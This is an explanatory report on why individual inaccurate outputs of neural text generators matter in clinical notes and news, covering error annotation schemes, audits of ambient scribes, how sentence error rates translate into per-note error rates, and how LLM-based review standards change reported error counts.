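# Why detecting individual inaccurate generations matters in healthcare and news applications of neural text generation

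## Generated text in clinics and newsrooms, and what counts as an inaccurate output

Neural text generation is writing by a trained neural network, today usually a large language model, rather than by hand-written rules. Hospitals use it to draft clinical notes, summarise patients' records and answer patients' messages. News organisations and technology companies use it for article summaries, sports commentary and answers to questions about the news. Each finished text is an output, and the material it should report, such as a consultation, a patient record, a table of match statistics or a news article, is its source.

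Many generated texts report their sources correctly, but some do not. A doctor about to treat a patient reads one note, and the average accuracy of the hospital's other notes matters little to that patient. Finding individual inaccurate texts is therefore a different task from measuring how often a system makes errors. The difficulty of finding them depends on how the errors arise and on what reviewers count as an error.

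### Where the texts appear

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic health record system, had adopted one by June 2025, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). A hospital can adopt an ambient scribe and still have most of its notes written without it. In one large academic health system, more than 2,400 clinicians gained access on the same day in January 2025, and by the end of March 20.1% of visit notes used it, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026).

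Other clinical uses are growing from a lower base. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians said they used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024. The share using it to summarise patients' charts rose from 12% to 28%, and to draft replies to messages on patient portals from 9% to 19%. These figures are based on physicians' own reports of what they use and don't measure how many texts AI generates.

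In news, automated company reports came first. The Associated Press, a news agency, began using algorithms to write up US companies' earnings in 2014, and its output rose from around 400 such stories a quarter to nearly 5,000, according to IR Impact's *Automated earnings coverage leads to trading volume increase, says report* (2017). More than half of the companies covered had received no agency coverage before. Automated coverage has also spread to sport, and recently to the leagues' own apps. Sports AI Radar's *Leagues and events are turning their apps into an AI second commentator* (2026), a trade site's survey, lists AI features from the Premier League, the NBA and Major League Baseball, and a golf tour whose AI comments on every player's shots, not just the leaders'.

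Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports that, across nine countries, 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week and 57% had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine. Many of those searches will have had nothing to do with news. Fewer people deliberately use an AI assistant for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts the figure at 10% weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, with only 1% calling it their main source. The most common uses are asking follow-up questions (42%), getting the latest news (35%) and asking for summaries (34%). In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said that they always or often clicked through to the original, so more than half of the users mostly read the answer on its own.

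### Two ways to produce a sentence

A template system writes text by filling gaps in fixed sentences with values from data. For an earthquake report, a journalist writes a sentence with gaps for the magnitude, place and time, and the program fills them in. More elaborate programs choose among many sentences and build them from parts. *Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, 2025) describes a forecast writer that the company Arria made for the UK Met Office in 2014. Its rules first detect patterns in the numbers, such as a chance of rain below 5% all day. They turn the pattern into a finding (the day will be dry) and link it with "but" to a second finding, that cloud is on the way. They then select the wording "staying dry" and finally apply grammar and capitalization. The result for Heathrow Airport included the sentence "Staying dry, but becoming cloudier from early evening and into Thursday."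 A developer can inspect each step to see why the program wrote what it did.

A large language model has no such steps to inspect. Its developers first train it on vast amounts of text, then on pairs of instructions and good responses. To write a match report, the model receives the statistics and an instruction. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the model generates the half-time score, the right figure usually has a high probability because the model has been trained to use the material it is given. Other plausible figures also have some probability, and no rule makes the model use the number from the correct cell of the table. The pick often involves chance, so two runs on the same source can differ. Reiter points out that a neural model still has to make all the decisions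 that the forecast rules make, from the pattern to the grammar, but it makes them somewhere inside the network.

The two methods fail differently. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes factual errors in a rule-based system as simply bugs in the code or errors in the source data. If the code picks up last year's profit instead of this year's, every story will have the same mistake until someone corrects the line. A wrong figure in the data feed causes errors in the stories that use it, and anyone who checks the feed can find it.

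In 2014, the Associated Press planned to check every automated story at first, then move to spot checks once it had worked out the problems. Philana Patterson, an editor there, later told Talking Biz News that testing had turned up a fair number of errors, that the agency and its suppliers had found ways to prevent them from recurring, and that mistakes had become rare. Spot checks suit a template system well because a bug that affects many stories will eventually appear in the sample, and a single fix then corrects it in all of them.

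That reasoning does not hold for a neural model. The model may report the half-time score correctly for ninety-nine games and get it wrong for the hundredth, without a faulty line of code causing the mistake. Better training or instructions can make such errors rarer, but a spot check only estimates how many outputs are wrong and does not identify the wrong ones outside the sample.

Inaccurate outputs are also hard to recognise from the prose. According to van Miltenburg and Lin's *Natural Language Generation* (2025), rule-based text tends to be correct but sometimes stiff, while neural text tends to be fluent but is sometimes false. A sentence with a wrong dose or score reads as smoothly as the sentences around it. Readers are not especially suspicious either. Simon reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers.

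In 2025, van Miltenburg and Lin still considered templates the most reliable way to generate standalone news text from data. But a template needs values to fill its gaps, and a conversation between a doctor and a patient does not provide them in a table. Reiter notes that rules are rare in systems that turn text into other text, and that even for data they take a lot of work to write and debug. Scribes, record summaries, drafted replies and article summaries all start largely from text, so clinics and newsrooms use neural tools for them and get the errors those tools make.

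### A basketball report with ten mistakes marked

To say that an output is inaccurate, someone has to point to what is wrong with it. Thomson and colleagues worked out a scheme for doing so on reports of basketball games, where detailed statistics make most statements easy to check. Their annotators highlight each faulty stretch of text and give it a type:

- A wrong name is an incorrect person, place, organisation or day of the week.
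- A wrong number is an incorrect figure, in digits or spelled out.
- A wrong word is any other incorrect word or phrase, such as "won" for "lost".
- A statement misleading in context is literally correct but leads the reader to a false conclusion.
- A statement that cannot be checked is one for which the information is missing or would take too long to find.

The last type, "other", includes phrases that make no sense. The authors tried finer linguistic categories but dropped them because some annotators struggled to understand them.

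Their worked example is a four-sentence account of the Memphis Grizzlies' 102–91 win over the Phoenix Suns in November 2014. The teams, the winner and the final score are right, but annotators found ten errors in the rest.

| In the generated text | In the game records | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Grizzlies' season so far: 5 wins, 2 losses | 5 wins, 0 losses | Wrong number |
| Game on Monday | Wednesday | Wrong name |
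| Talking Stick Resort Arena | US Airways Center | Wrong name |
| Grizzlies had a "strong" first half | They did not play it well | Wrong word |
| Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in that half | The Suns scored more | Wrong word |
| Grizzlies' first-half points: 59 | 46 | Wrong number |
| Suns' first-half points: 42 | 52 | Wrong number |
| Marc Gasol, with 18 points, "leading" the Grizzlies | Mike Conley led with 24 | Wrong word |
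| Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points | Thomas scored 15, for the Suns | Misleading in context |
| Thomas averages 19 points so far this season | Not available in this form | Cannot be checked |

The four errors about the first half are consistent with one another. If the score had been 59–42, the Grizzlies would have outscored the Suns and "strong" would be a fair description. A reader who has only the text therefore has no reason to doubt the false account.

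The error in the sentence about Isaiah Thomas is the hardest to catch. Thomas did score 15 points, so checking the name and point total against the statistics would reveal no mistake. But the sentence follows one about the Grizzlies' leading scorer, and "added" suggests that Thomas helped the Grizzlies win, when he actually played for the Suns. A clinical note could mislead in the same way if it put a patient's true remark about last month, "no chest pain", in a paragraph about how the patient feels today.

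The example is partly artificial. Thomson and colleagues describe it as the work of one neural system, but Thomson and Reiter (2020), who first printed a longer version in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, explained that they had combined fragments of several systems' texts and adjusted the result by hand. The example illustrates the scheme but is not evidence of how often errors occur.

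Thomson and colleagues had annotators mark errors in thirty real outputs from each of three neural systems, which dated from 2017, 2019 and 2020. The reports were about 300 words long and averaged 24.3, 18.8 and 16.8 errors respectively. These were specialised models that predate today's large language models, so the figures don't indicate error rates in 2026. The comparison with human writers is less dated. Forty reports written by people averaged 1.58 errors each, excluding statements the annotators could not check. This surprised the researchers, who had thought those texts were of very high quality.

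Human writers made more statements that nobody could check than the neural systems did (3.25 per text against about one), probably because the writers had first-hand information and knew the teams' history. The neural systems had no data to support such statements, and the ones they produced almost always proved false. An annotator who cannot check a statement should therefore consider who or what wrote the text, and lean towards treating the statement as wrong if it came from a neural system.

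### Fabrication, omission and the counting of errors

Two further types of error are fabrication and omission. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support. An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out. Fabrication overlaps with the types in the basketball scheme. For example, the 59 points are both a wrong number and a fabrication, since the figure in the statistics is 46.

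Omissions do not fit the scheme. In a simple task, such as describing a restaurant from a handful of attributes, researchers can count every missing attribute as an omission. But a 300-word basketball report cannot contain a thousand data points, so Thomson and colleagues treat what it leaves out as a question of selection, not accuracy. That approach is sensible for basketball but not for clinical notes, where leaving out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned can do harm even if every sentence in the note is true. This is why the definition includes the word "important", which requires somebody to judge what the text is for. Omissions are also hard to find because there is nothing in the output to highlight, so the reviewer has to check the source for what is missing.

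Even for errors that appear in the text, the count depends on the annotation convention. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds, but those figures belong to another player, Solomon Hill. One annotator could mark one wrong name and another could mark two wrong numbers, and both would be right. Thomson and colleagues tell annotators to prefer the smaller number of marks. The output contains an error either way, so a yes-or-no judgment of the whole text is more consistent than an error count.

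A yes-or-no judgment of accuracy also has a weakness, because it does not separate minor errors from serious ones. The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its seriousness. If a player took nine rebounds, "ten" is arguably a worse mistake than "eight", though both are off by one, because ten can turn the performance into a "double-double", a mark of distinction in basketball. The scheme gives all errors equal weight, but its developers suggest adding a label for severity. They also expect other fields to need their own error types, such as wrong medications in medical reports and wrong company names in financial news. Practitioners on a 2021 industry panel warned that even rare errors may be enough to make users abandon a system.

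### Faithful to the source, or true

This leaves open whether an output should be checked for fidelity, meaning that the source supports it, or for truth, meaning that it describes the world correctly. An output that passes one check usually passes the other, but Thomson and Reiter give a case where it may not. One system wrote that the Suns' next game would be away to the Boston Celtics, although it had no information about the next game. The sentence is unfaithful to the source even if it happens to be correct, but it is untrue only if the Suns were to play somewhere else or against another team. Their next game was in fact at home to the Sacramento Kings, but Thomson and Reiter would not have counted the sentence as an error if the guess had been correct.

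They chose truth because they think users want it, and because an annotator who knows basketball can then use any available reference. Thomson and colleagues add that useful reports contain inferences that are likely but not certain, such as that a Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis. A strict test of fidelity would always count that as an error if the data did not give the venue. They suggest that a medical system might mark such an inference with "probably".

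The case for fidelity is stronger for a clinical note, which records what happened in the consultation. If the note contains a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned, the clinician needs to know that nothing in the consultation supports it, even if the patient later turns out to be allergic. For news answers, truth may be the only standard a reviewer can apply when the assistant draws on databases, reports and the open internet. Thomson and colleagues observe that it is almost impossible to specify exactly what information systems of this kind used.

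An output can also be faithful to its source but false. This happens when a patient reports the wrong dose of a medicine, or a news article has the wrong date, and the output repeats the error. Software that compares an output only with its source will not detect such errors.

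## Why a good average does not make a single text safe to use

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried out an ambient scribe and rated 356 of its draft notes. They looked for omissions, fabrications, biased wording and accidental inclusions, such as a physician's remark that the note attributed to the patient, and graded each problem by the harm it could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) converted these grades into a score out of 4 for each note. The median score was 4.0, the maximum, yet 19 of the notes (5.3%) had an error graded 4 or 5 for potential harm.

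The median describes the pilot fairly, but it did not help the patient whose note falsely recorded diabetes, an error graded 4. The physicians created 7,545 notes with the scribe during the pilot. Of the rated notes, 5.3% had a serious error, and if those notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 did too. Someone who knows only this rate has equal reason to distrust every note and cannot tell which ones have the errors.

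### Harm depends on which text is wrong, and how

The errors in the pilot ranged from trivial to dangerous, but an error count gives them all the same weight. One note included the irrelevant detail that the patient could use a computer (grade 1). Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed (grade 4). A third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed (grade 5).

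Even the score for a single note can hide a dangerous error. Taylor and colleagues gave each note up to one point for each of the four kinds of problem and deducted 0.2 points per grade of severity. A note whose only fault is a false diabetes diagnosis therefore scores 3.2 out of 4. A note with a grade 1 problem of every kind also scores 3.2, though physicians would not consider the two equally safe. A simple percentage can also hide an error, since a 30-sentence note with one wrong dose is 97% accurate by sentence. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, therefore argue for judging long outputs part by part, so that a user can repair the faulty part and keep the rest.

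It also matters whether users can predict the errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as managing a database, can have the same success rate even though one fails only at a known type of task and the other fails at random. Similarly, a scribe that made errors only in medication doses would be easier to use safely than one that made the same number of errors anywhere in the note, because the clinician would know which lines to check. The paper also keeps safety out of its overall reliability score, so that a good average doesn't hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

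Reiter (2026) argues in *NLG Evaluation* that a medical model is not acceptable if it gives good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in 0.1%. He says a representative sample is enough to estimate average performance, but finding the worst cases means looking everywhere, including at unusual inputs that are hard to anticipate. If one note in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 500 notes chosen at random has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful ones. At that rate, a hospital that generates 100,000 notes a year would have about 100 harmful notes.

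### Fifty doctors and 12,999 sentences

Many published error rates are per sentence, and these look much smaller than the corresponding rates per note. An often-cited example comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which reports 18 experiments with 25 notes each. In most of them, a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Fifty doctors helped check the notes. Two clinicians compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

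The doctors marked fabricated sentences in the notes and clinically relevant sentences in the transcripts that the notes left out. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

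The two rates can't be added because their denominators differ, so it is better to count errors per note. The 450 notes averaged 0.42 fabrications and 3.8 omissions each. A fabrication was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. Few readers would guess from a rate of 1.47% that the notes contained 370 major errors in total, or about 0.8 per note.

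The danger also depended on the kind of fabrication. Of the 191 fabrications, 82 were inventions and 56 contradicted a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a condition a cause that nobody had stated. Major fabrications were most common in the plan, the part of a note that often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about the contradictions, because a reader who was not at the consultation may not be able to tell which version is true.

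All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor, and they used the experiments to improve the company's prompts. A vendor has an interest in low error rates, although the study's prompts are public and its doctors were volunteers who earned £5 a note. The 1.47% also combines very different conditions, which is a bigger problem. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and those 25 notes had 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of the total. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. The 1.47% is therefore not the error rate of any particular product, especially not one sold in 2026, but it does show how a sentence error rate relates to an output error rate.

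### From a sentence error rate to an output error rate

Let *p* be the sentence error rate and *n* the number of sentences in the output. The chance that one sentence is correct is 1 − *p*. Suppose that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sentence makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *n* sentences are correct is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance *P* that the output has at least one error is

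*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The notes that the doctors checked averaged 29 sentences. With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 30, the chance that every sentence is correct is 0.9853^30, or about 0.64. About 36% of notes (*P*) would therefore contain a fabrication, even though more than 98% of sentences do not. The table also covers other lengths and major fabrications alone, which occurred in 0.65% of sentences.

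| Sentences in the output | At least one fabrication | At least one major fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 30 | 36% | 18% |
| 60 | 59% | 32% |

By the same formula, limiting fabrications to one 30-sentence note in 100 would require a scribe with an error rate no higher than about one sentence in 3,000.

Length may matter even more than the formula implies, because *p* can rise in longer texts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google. About 94.5% of the facts were supported in 100-word biographies, and about 90.5% in those of about 500 words. They concluded that the model used its most reliable knowledge first and then had to add less reliable details. A scribe works from a transcript rather than from memory, so the effect on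 clinical notes could be smaller.

### When several errors fall in the same text

Errors are probably not independent, and for a given number of errors, the more they cluster in the same outputs, the fewer outputs are affected. Whether or not errors are independent, the output error rate equals the average number of errors per output divided by the average number of errors per faulty output. Asgari and colleagues counted 191 fabrications in 450 notes. If no two had been in the same note, 42% of the notes would have been faulty. If faulty notes had averaged two each, the share would have been 21%. If every sentence of a faulty note had been a fabrication, seven notes could have contained all 191.

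Errors may cluster partly because some consultations are harder to write up than others. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of the 141 UK general practitioners who used ambient AI tools reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% reported more for patients with complex medical histories.

Another possible reason is that one error leads to the next, since a language model builds on what it has already written. The evidence for this is mixed. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices, and planted errors in the text written so far. The errors made later parts more likely to be wrong. But when Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of a biography, such as the subject's date of birth, the accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point and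 later sentences were unaffected. This is probably because facts in a biography depend less on one another than steps in a calculation do. Some facts in a clinical note depend on one another and some don't, so a wrong diagnosis could lead to a wrong plan, but a wrong allergy need not affect the family history.

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to formulas of this type. They argue that long texts would almost never be correct if every word were equally likely to be wrong, whereas in practice errors cluster at a few difficult decisions, and a text twice as long does not necessarily contain twice as many of these. This is a good reason not to extend the table to very long outputs, but it doesn't lower the estimate for a 30-sentence note when the average sentence error rate is already known. If all the errors occurred in one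 difficult sentence per note, such as the medication list, no note would have more than one error, and the share of faulty notes would be as high as that error rate allows. The share is lower only when some notes contain several errors.

Two sets of real notes show roughly how many errors a faulty note contains. In the Davis pilot, physicians reported 142 errors in 114 faulty notes, or 1.25 per note, though their form recorded each kind of problem only once per note and so missed repeats. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found an average of between 1.5 and 3 distinct errors per faulty note, depending on how duplicates are counted. Dividing 42% by these figures gives an output error rate of between 14% and 34%. This is a rough estimate, because both error counts include omissions and come from other products. It suggests that 36%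 is somewhat too high, but the true rate is still many times 1.47%.

If errors cluster in complicated consultations, the average error rate overstates the risk for a patient with a sore throat and understates it for one with six conditions and a carer in the room.

### What buyers of these systems ask for

Vendors of text generation systems knew about this problem before large language models became common. At the 2021 International Natural Language Generation conference, four practitioners from Monok, Arria, Ax Semantics and Juji discussed what users want. According to Reiter's summary in *INLG*, they considered trust essential. Users come to trust a system over time as it does a good job, but lose that trust very quickly when it produces inaccurate or ungrammatical text. Inaccuracy can be especially damaging, because a company that fears lawsuits or harm to its brand will not use the system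 at all.

Some companies therefore ask to see every text that the system could produce. The developer of a small template system can come close to this by printing each sentence with sample values. Nobody can come close with a neural model, because it can word even one set of facts in an enormous number of ways.

Reiter concluded from the discussion that a system that reliably produces decent texts is better than one that produces a mixture of excellent and dreadful texts, even if the mixture has a higher average quality. Suppose one system scores 7 out of 10 on every text, while another scores 9 on 95 texts out of 100 and 1 on the other five. The second has the better average, 8.6, but a hospital could reasonably prefer the first. In *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*, Reiter (2024) later described large language models as usually very good and occasionally awful, and added that it is hard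 to predict when they will do badly.

The panel is weak evidence of how users behave, because four vendors were describing their customers and Reiter cautioned that the summary was a personal interpretation. Later events also fit poorly with the claim about trust. Hospitals have rapidly adopted ambient scribes despite their errors, and most people who use AI for news said in Simon's survey that they trusted the answers. Perhaps users forgive more than the panel expected, or don't notice most of the errors. The second possibility is more worrying because users can't correct errors they don't notice.

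### Where an average is enough

Averages are the right basis for choosing between systems, and Asgari and colleagues used them this way. Across one series of prompts, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 in 25 notes. They also tried extracting the facts first, but dropped the idea when major fabrications rose to 25, from 4 with an earlier prompt. They could make these decisions without knowing which future notes would be wrong. Such comparisons need enough notes, however. Another change of prompt cut major fabrications from 4 to 1, a difference that could easily be chance. They also need to account for severity and include omissions as well as fabrications. Of the two best prompts, one produced one major fabrication and ten major omissions in 25 notes, while the other produced two major fabrications and no major omissions. A buyer who looked only at fabrications would pick the first, which made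 11 major errors in total, over the second, which made 2. Even with the second prompt, somebody would still have to find the two major fabrications.

An average is enough to judge a product when every likely error is minor, as with most automated commentary on a golf shot. It is not enough for clinical notes, because the same scribe makes both trivial and dangerous errors. Most errors do little harm. In the Davis pilot, physicians gave 119 of the 142 errors a grade of 3 or lower, and 52% of the general practitioners who used ambient AI considered its errors insignificant or minor. But the general practitioners could judge only the errors they found, so their assessment leaves out any they missed.

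A stronger reason to accept an imperfect average is that someone will check the text later. Clinicians are supposed to read and correct a scribe's draft before they sign it, and Reiter notes that in many settings a generated text serves best as a draft for a person to edit. Success is then measured by the average time the editor needs to produce a good text. Occasional dreadful drafts waste little time if the editor recognises them at once and starts again. If clinicians caught nine in ten of the serious errors in the Davis notes, the share of notes with such an error would fall from 5.3% to about 0.5%. But this argument depends on how reliably the person checking can find individual errors, which an average does not identify. It does not hold for a news answer that goes straight to a reader who never opens the original article.

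People also make mistakes, as defenders of these tools point out. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, the clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications than the model's, though fewer omissions. This is a good reason not to demand perfection from software, and such a comparison can help a hospital decide whether to adopt a scribe. But it doesn't help a patient whose note has the wrong dose, whether a person or a model wrote it. If anything, it is a reason to check notes written by people as well.

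## How clinical texts go wrong, and how often

An ambient scribe typically uses speech recognition software to turn a recording into a transcript, then a language model to turn the transcript into a note. Either step can introduce errors, and the finished note rarely shows which one did. A reviewer can find the language model's errors by comparing the note with the transcript, but a speech recognition error that carries over into the note can only be identified from the recording or by someone who was in the room.

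### From speech to transcript

Drug names are a weak point, though some mistakes are absurd enough to spot easily. Cardiologists who used Epic's scribe in Dutch report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that it turned pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a Dutch phrase meaning "patient reports no fun".

A mishearing is more dangerous when the wrong word names another drug. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found a note in which Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine. In another, the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps had become nifedipine, which lowers blood pressure. Mishearing is the likely cause, because the same product wrote both notes from audio and the names sound somewhat alike.

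Dropping a single word can reverse the meaning of a clinical record. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe left out "null", and the patient was told that the test had found this damage.

In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 31% of the general practitioners who used these tools reported more errors in non-English consultations. Some information is never spoken, for example when a patient holds up a box of tablets instead of reading out the label. Fox and colleagues cite a simulation of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

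When part of a recording is inaudible, the scribe may invent the missing words. In a mock consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A clinician who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

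This probably happens because language models write likely continuations of text. Clinical notes normally state a name and an allergy status, so a specific entry is more likely than a remark that the recording was unclear, unless training or instructions have made that remark likely. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked a gap as unknown, so their audit does not show how often a gap leads to an invention.

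### From transcript to note

Fox and colleagues gave one product, which they call Scribe A, written transcripts instead of audio, so its errors must come from the writing step, not from mishearing speech.

In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately withdrew the suggestion: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note read "Thumb spica applied". A reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find the phrase and might conclude that the note was right.

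Generated notes can also record plans as completed events. A clinician meant to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, through reception, but Scribe C's note said it was performed in clinic that day. The same product recorded a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both. The next clinician to read these notes could assume that the ECG had been done, or that the patient was taking both drugs.

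Telephone consultations produced some of the strangest notes. In one consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The description came from the patient, so the words may be accurate, but a later reader will take them for a clinician's observation. Another note by Scribe C listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the measurements from the consultation. It also changed the temperature from 37°C to 13.7°C, though a reader would notice that error.

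Other errors attach a fact to the wrong person or moment. One note attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother. Another recorded that the clinician had advised the patient on the risks of aspirin, when the clinician had asked whether a previous doctor had done so. An expert interviewed by Medical Economics (2025) had seen similar cases, including patients' words attributed to the clinician and a drug the patient had stopped taking recorded as a new prescription. The Dutch cardiologists once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described a history of cancer.

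Omissions can arise from the way a product lays out its notes. In 22 consultations, Scribe A left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated. For example, one clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis. This happened in both note formats that Fox and colleagues tested with Scribe A. The other two products did not show this pattern. A vendor could probably fix a recurring error like this for every user at once, but the invented aspirin allergy was not part of such a pattern.

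### An audit of 565 notes

To find out how common such errors are, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through the three scribes in June and August 2026. Of these, 57 were mock UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and designed 30 of them to include details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribe A wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

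AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note and its transcript twelve times, looking for one specific type of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 were then each told to refute every candidate they defensibly could. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed, and 618 candidates remained.

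The 618 findings fell in 177 notes, which gives an output error rate of 31.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.0% to 35.6%. Several passes could find the same mistake, and the authors estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The most common types, and two rarer ones, were these:

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | A, B, C |
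| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Stated diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | A |
| "Yesterday" or similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | B, C |
| Remote consultation written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A, C |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A, B |

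The number of consultations affected is often a better guide to how common an error is than the number of findings. All 11 findings about a retracted treatment concern the same thumb splint, so they prove that such an error can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. Allergy and medication errors occurred in 33 consultations and with all three products, so they are much more likely to recur elsewhere.

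Invented names and dates may be less common in practice. The scribes had no patient records, whereas a product connected to a hospital's system would usually have the patient's name and sex. It would also have the date of the visit, so it could properly work out what "yesterday" meant. Excluding invented identities lowers the output error rate to 27.3%, and excluding invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. The two types made up 22% of the findings, but most of the affected notes also contained other errors. Fox and colleagues warn against treating 24.8% as the rate for a connected product, because access to the record might prevent other errors too.

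Scribe A had errors in 21.3% of its notes, Scribe B in 40.4% and Scribe C in 42.3%. Scribe A worked from transcripts and the other two from audio, but the products also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the audio. The authors decline to rank the products. A fair test of the effect of audio would run the same product on both audio and a perfect transcript.

### How much to trust the count

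Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This suggests few of the 618 findings are false alarms, though the two samples total only 33.

The clinicians also saw 13 candidates that the models had rated as important but refuted, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. So the audit probably missed many errors that a doctor would want corrected. But the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown, since between them they accepted 45 of 46 items. The samples contained no deliberately false candidates to test this.

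The audit also did not cover errors that Opus 5 never proposed or the 7,780 candidates it discarded as unimportant. The material limits the result too, because no real patients took part, all the consultations were in English, and real ones are often longer and messier. The share of faulty notes was 43.4% for the UK consultations, 28.3% for the US visits and 18.3% for the authors' scenarios with planted details, so a different mixture would have given a different overall share.

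The authors work for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI and may benefit when buyers worry about errors. But they used none of its products in the audit, and they published their prompts, all 618 findings and the supporting lines from the transcripts. They did not publish the notes or name the scribes, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot check the rates reported for the three products.

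The Ontario auditor general found similar problems in a smaller test. AI scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or fabricated content from two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

### The same candidates under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on the review standard. They selected 115 of the notes and had Opus 5 judge the notes' 1,295 candidates again. They changed only the instruction, keeping the model, its settings and the evidence the same.

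The original, strict instruction was to refute a candidate if at all defensible, and to do so whenever in doubt. Paraphrases, reasonable clinical inferences and immaterial differences did not count as errors. The lenient instruction was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. Because the authors had stored each model's separate verdicts, they could compare four versions of the review:

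| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models plus a deciding vote, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, Opus 5 upheld more than eight times as many candidates, and the share of notes judged faulty rose from about a quarter to nearly all, although the notes were the same. A vendor could describe the same product as accurate in 72% of notes or in fewer than 4%, and each figure would be correct under the review standard that produced it.

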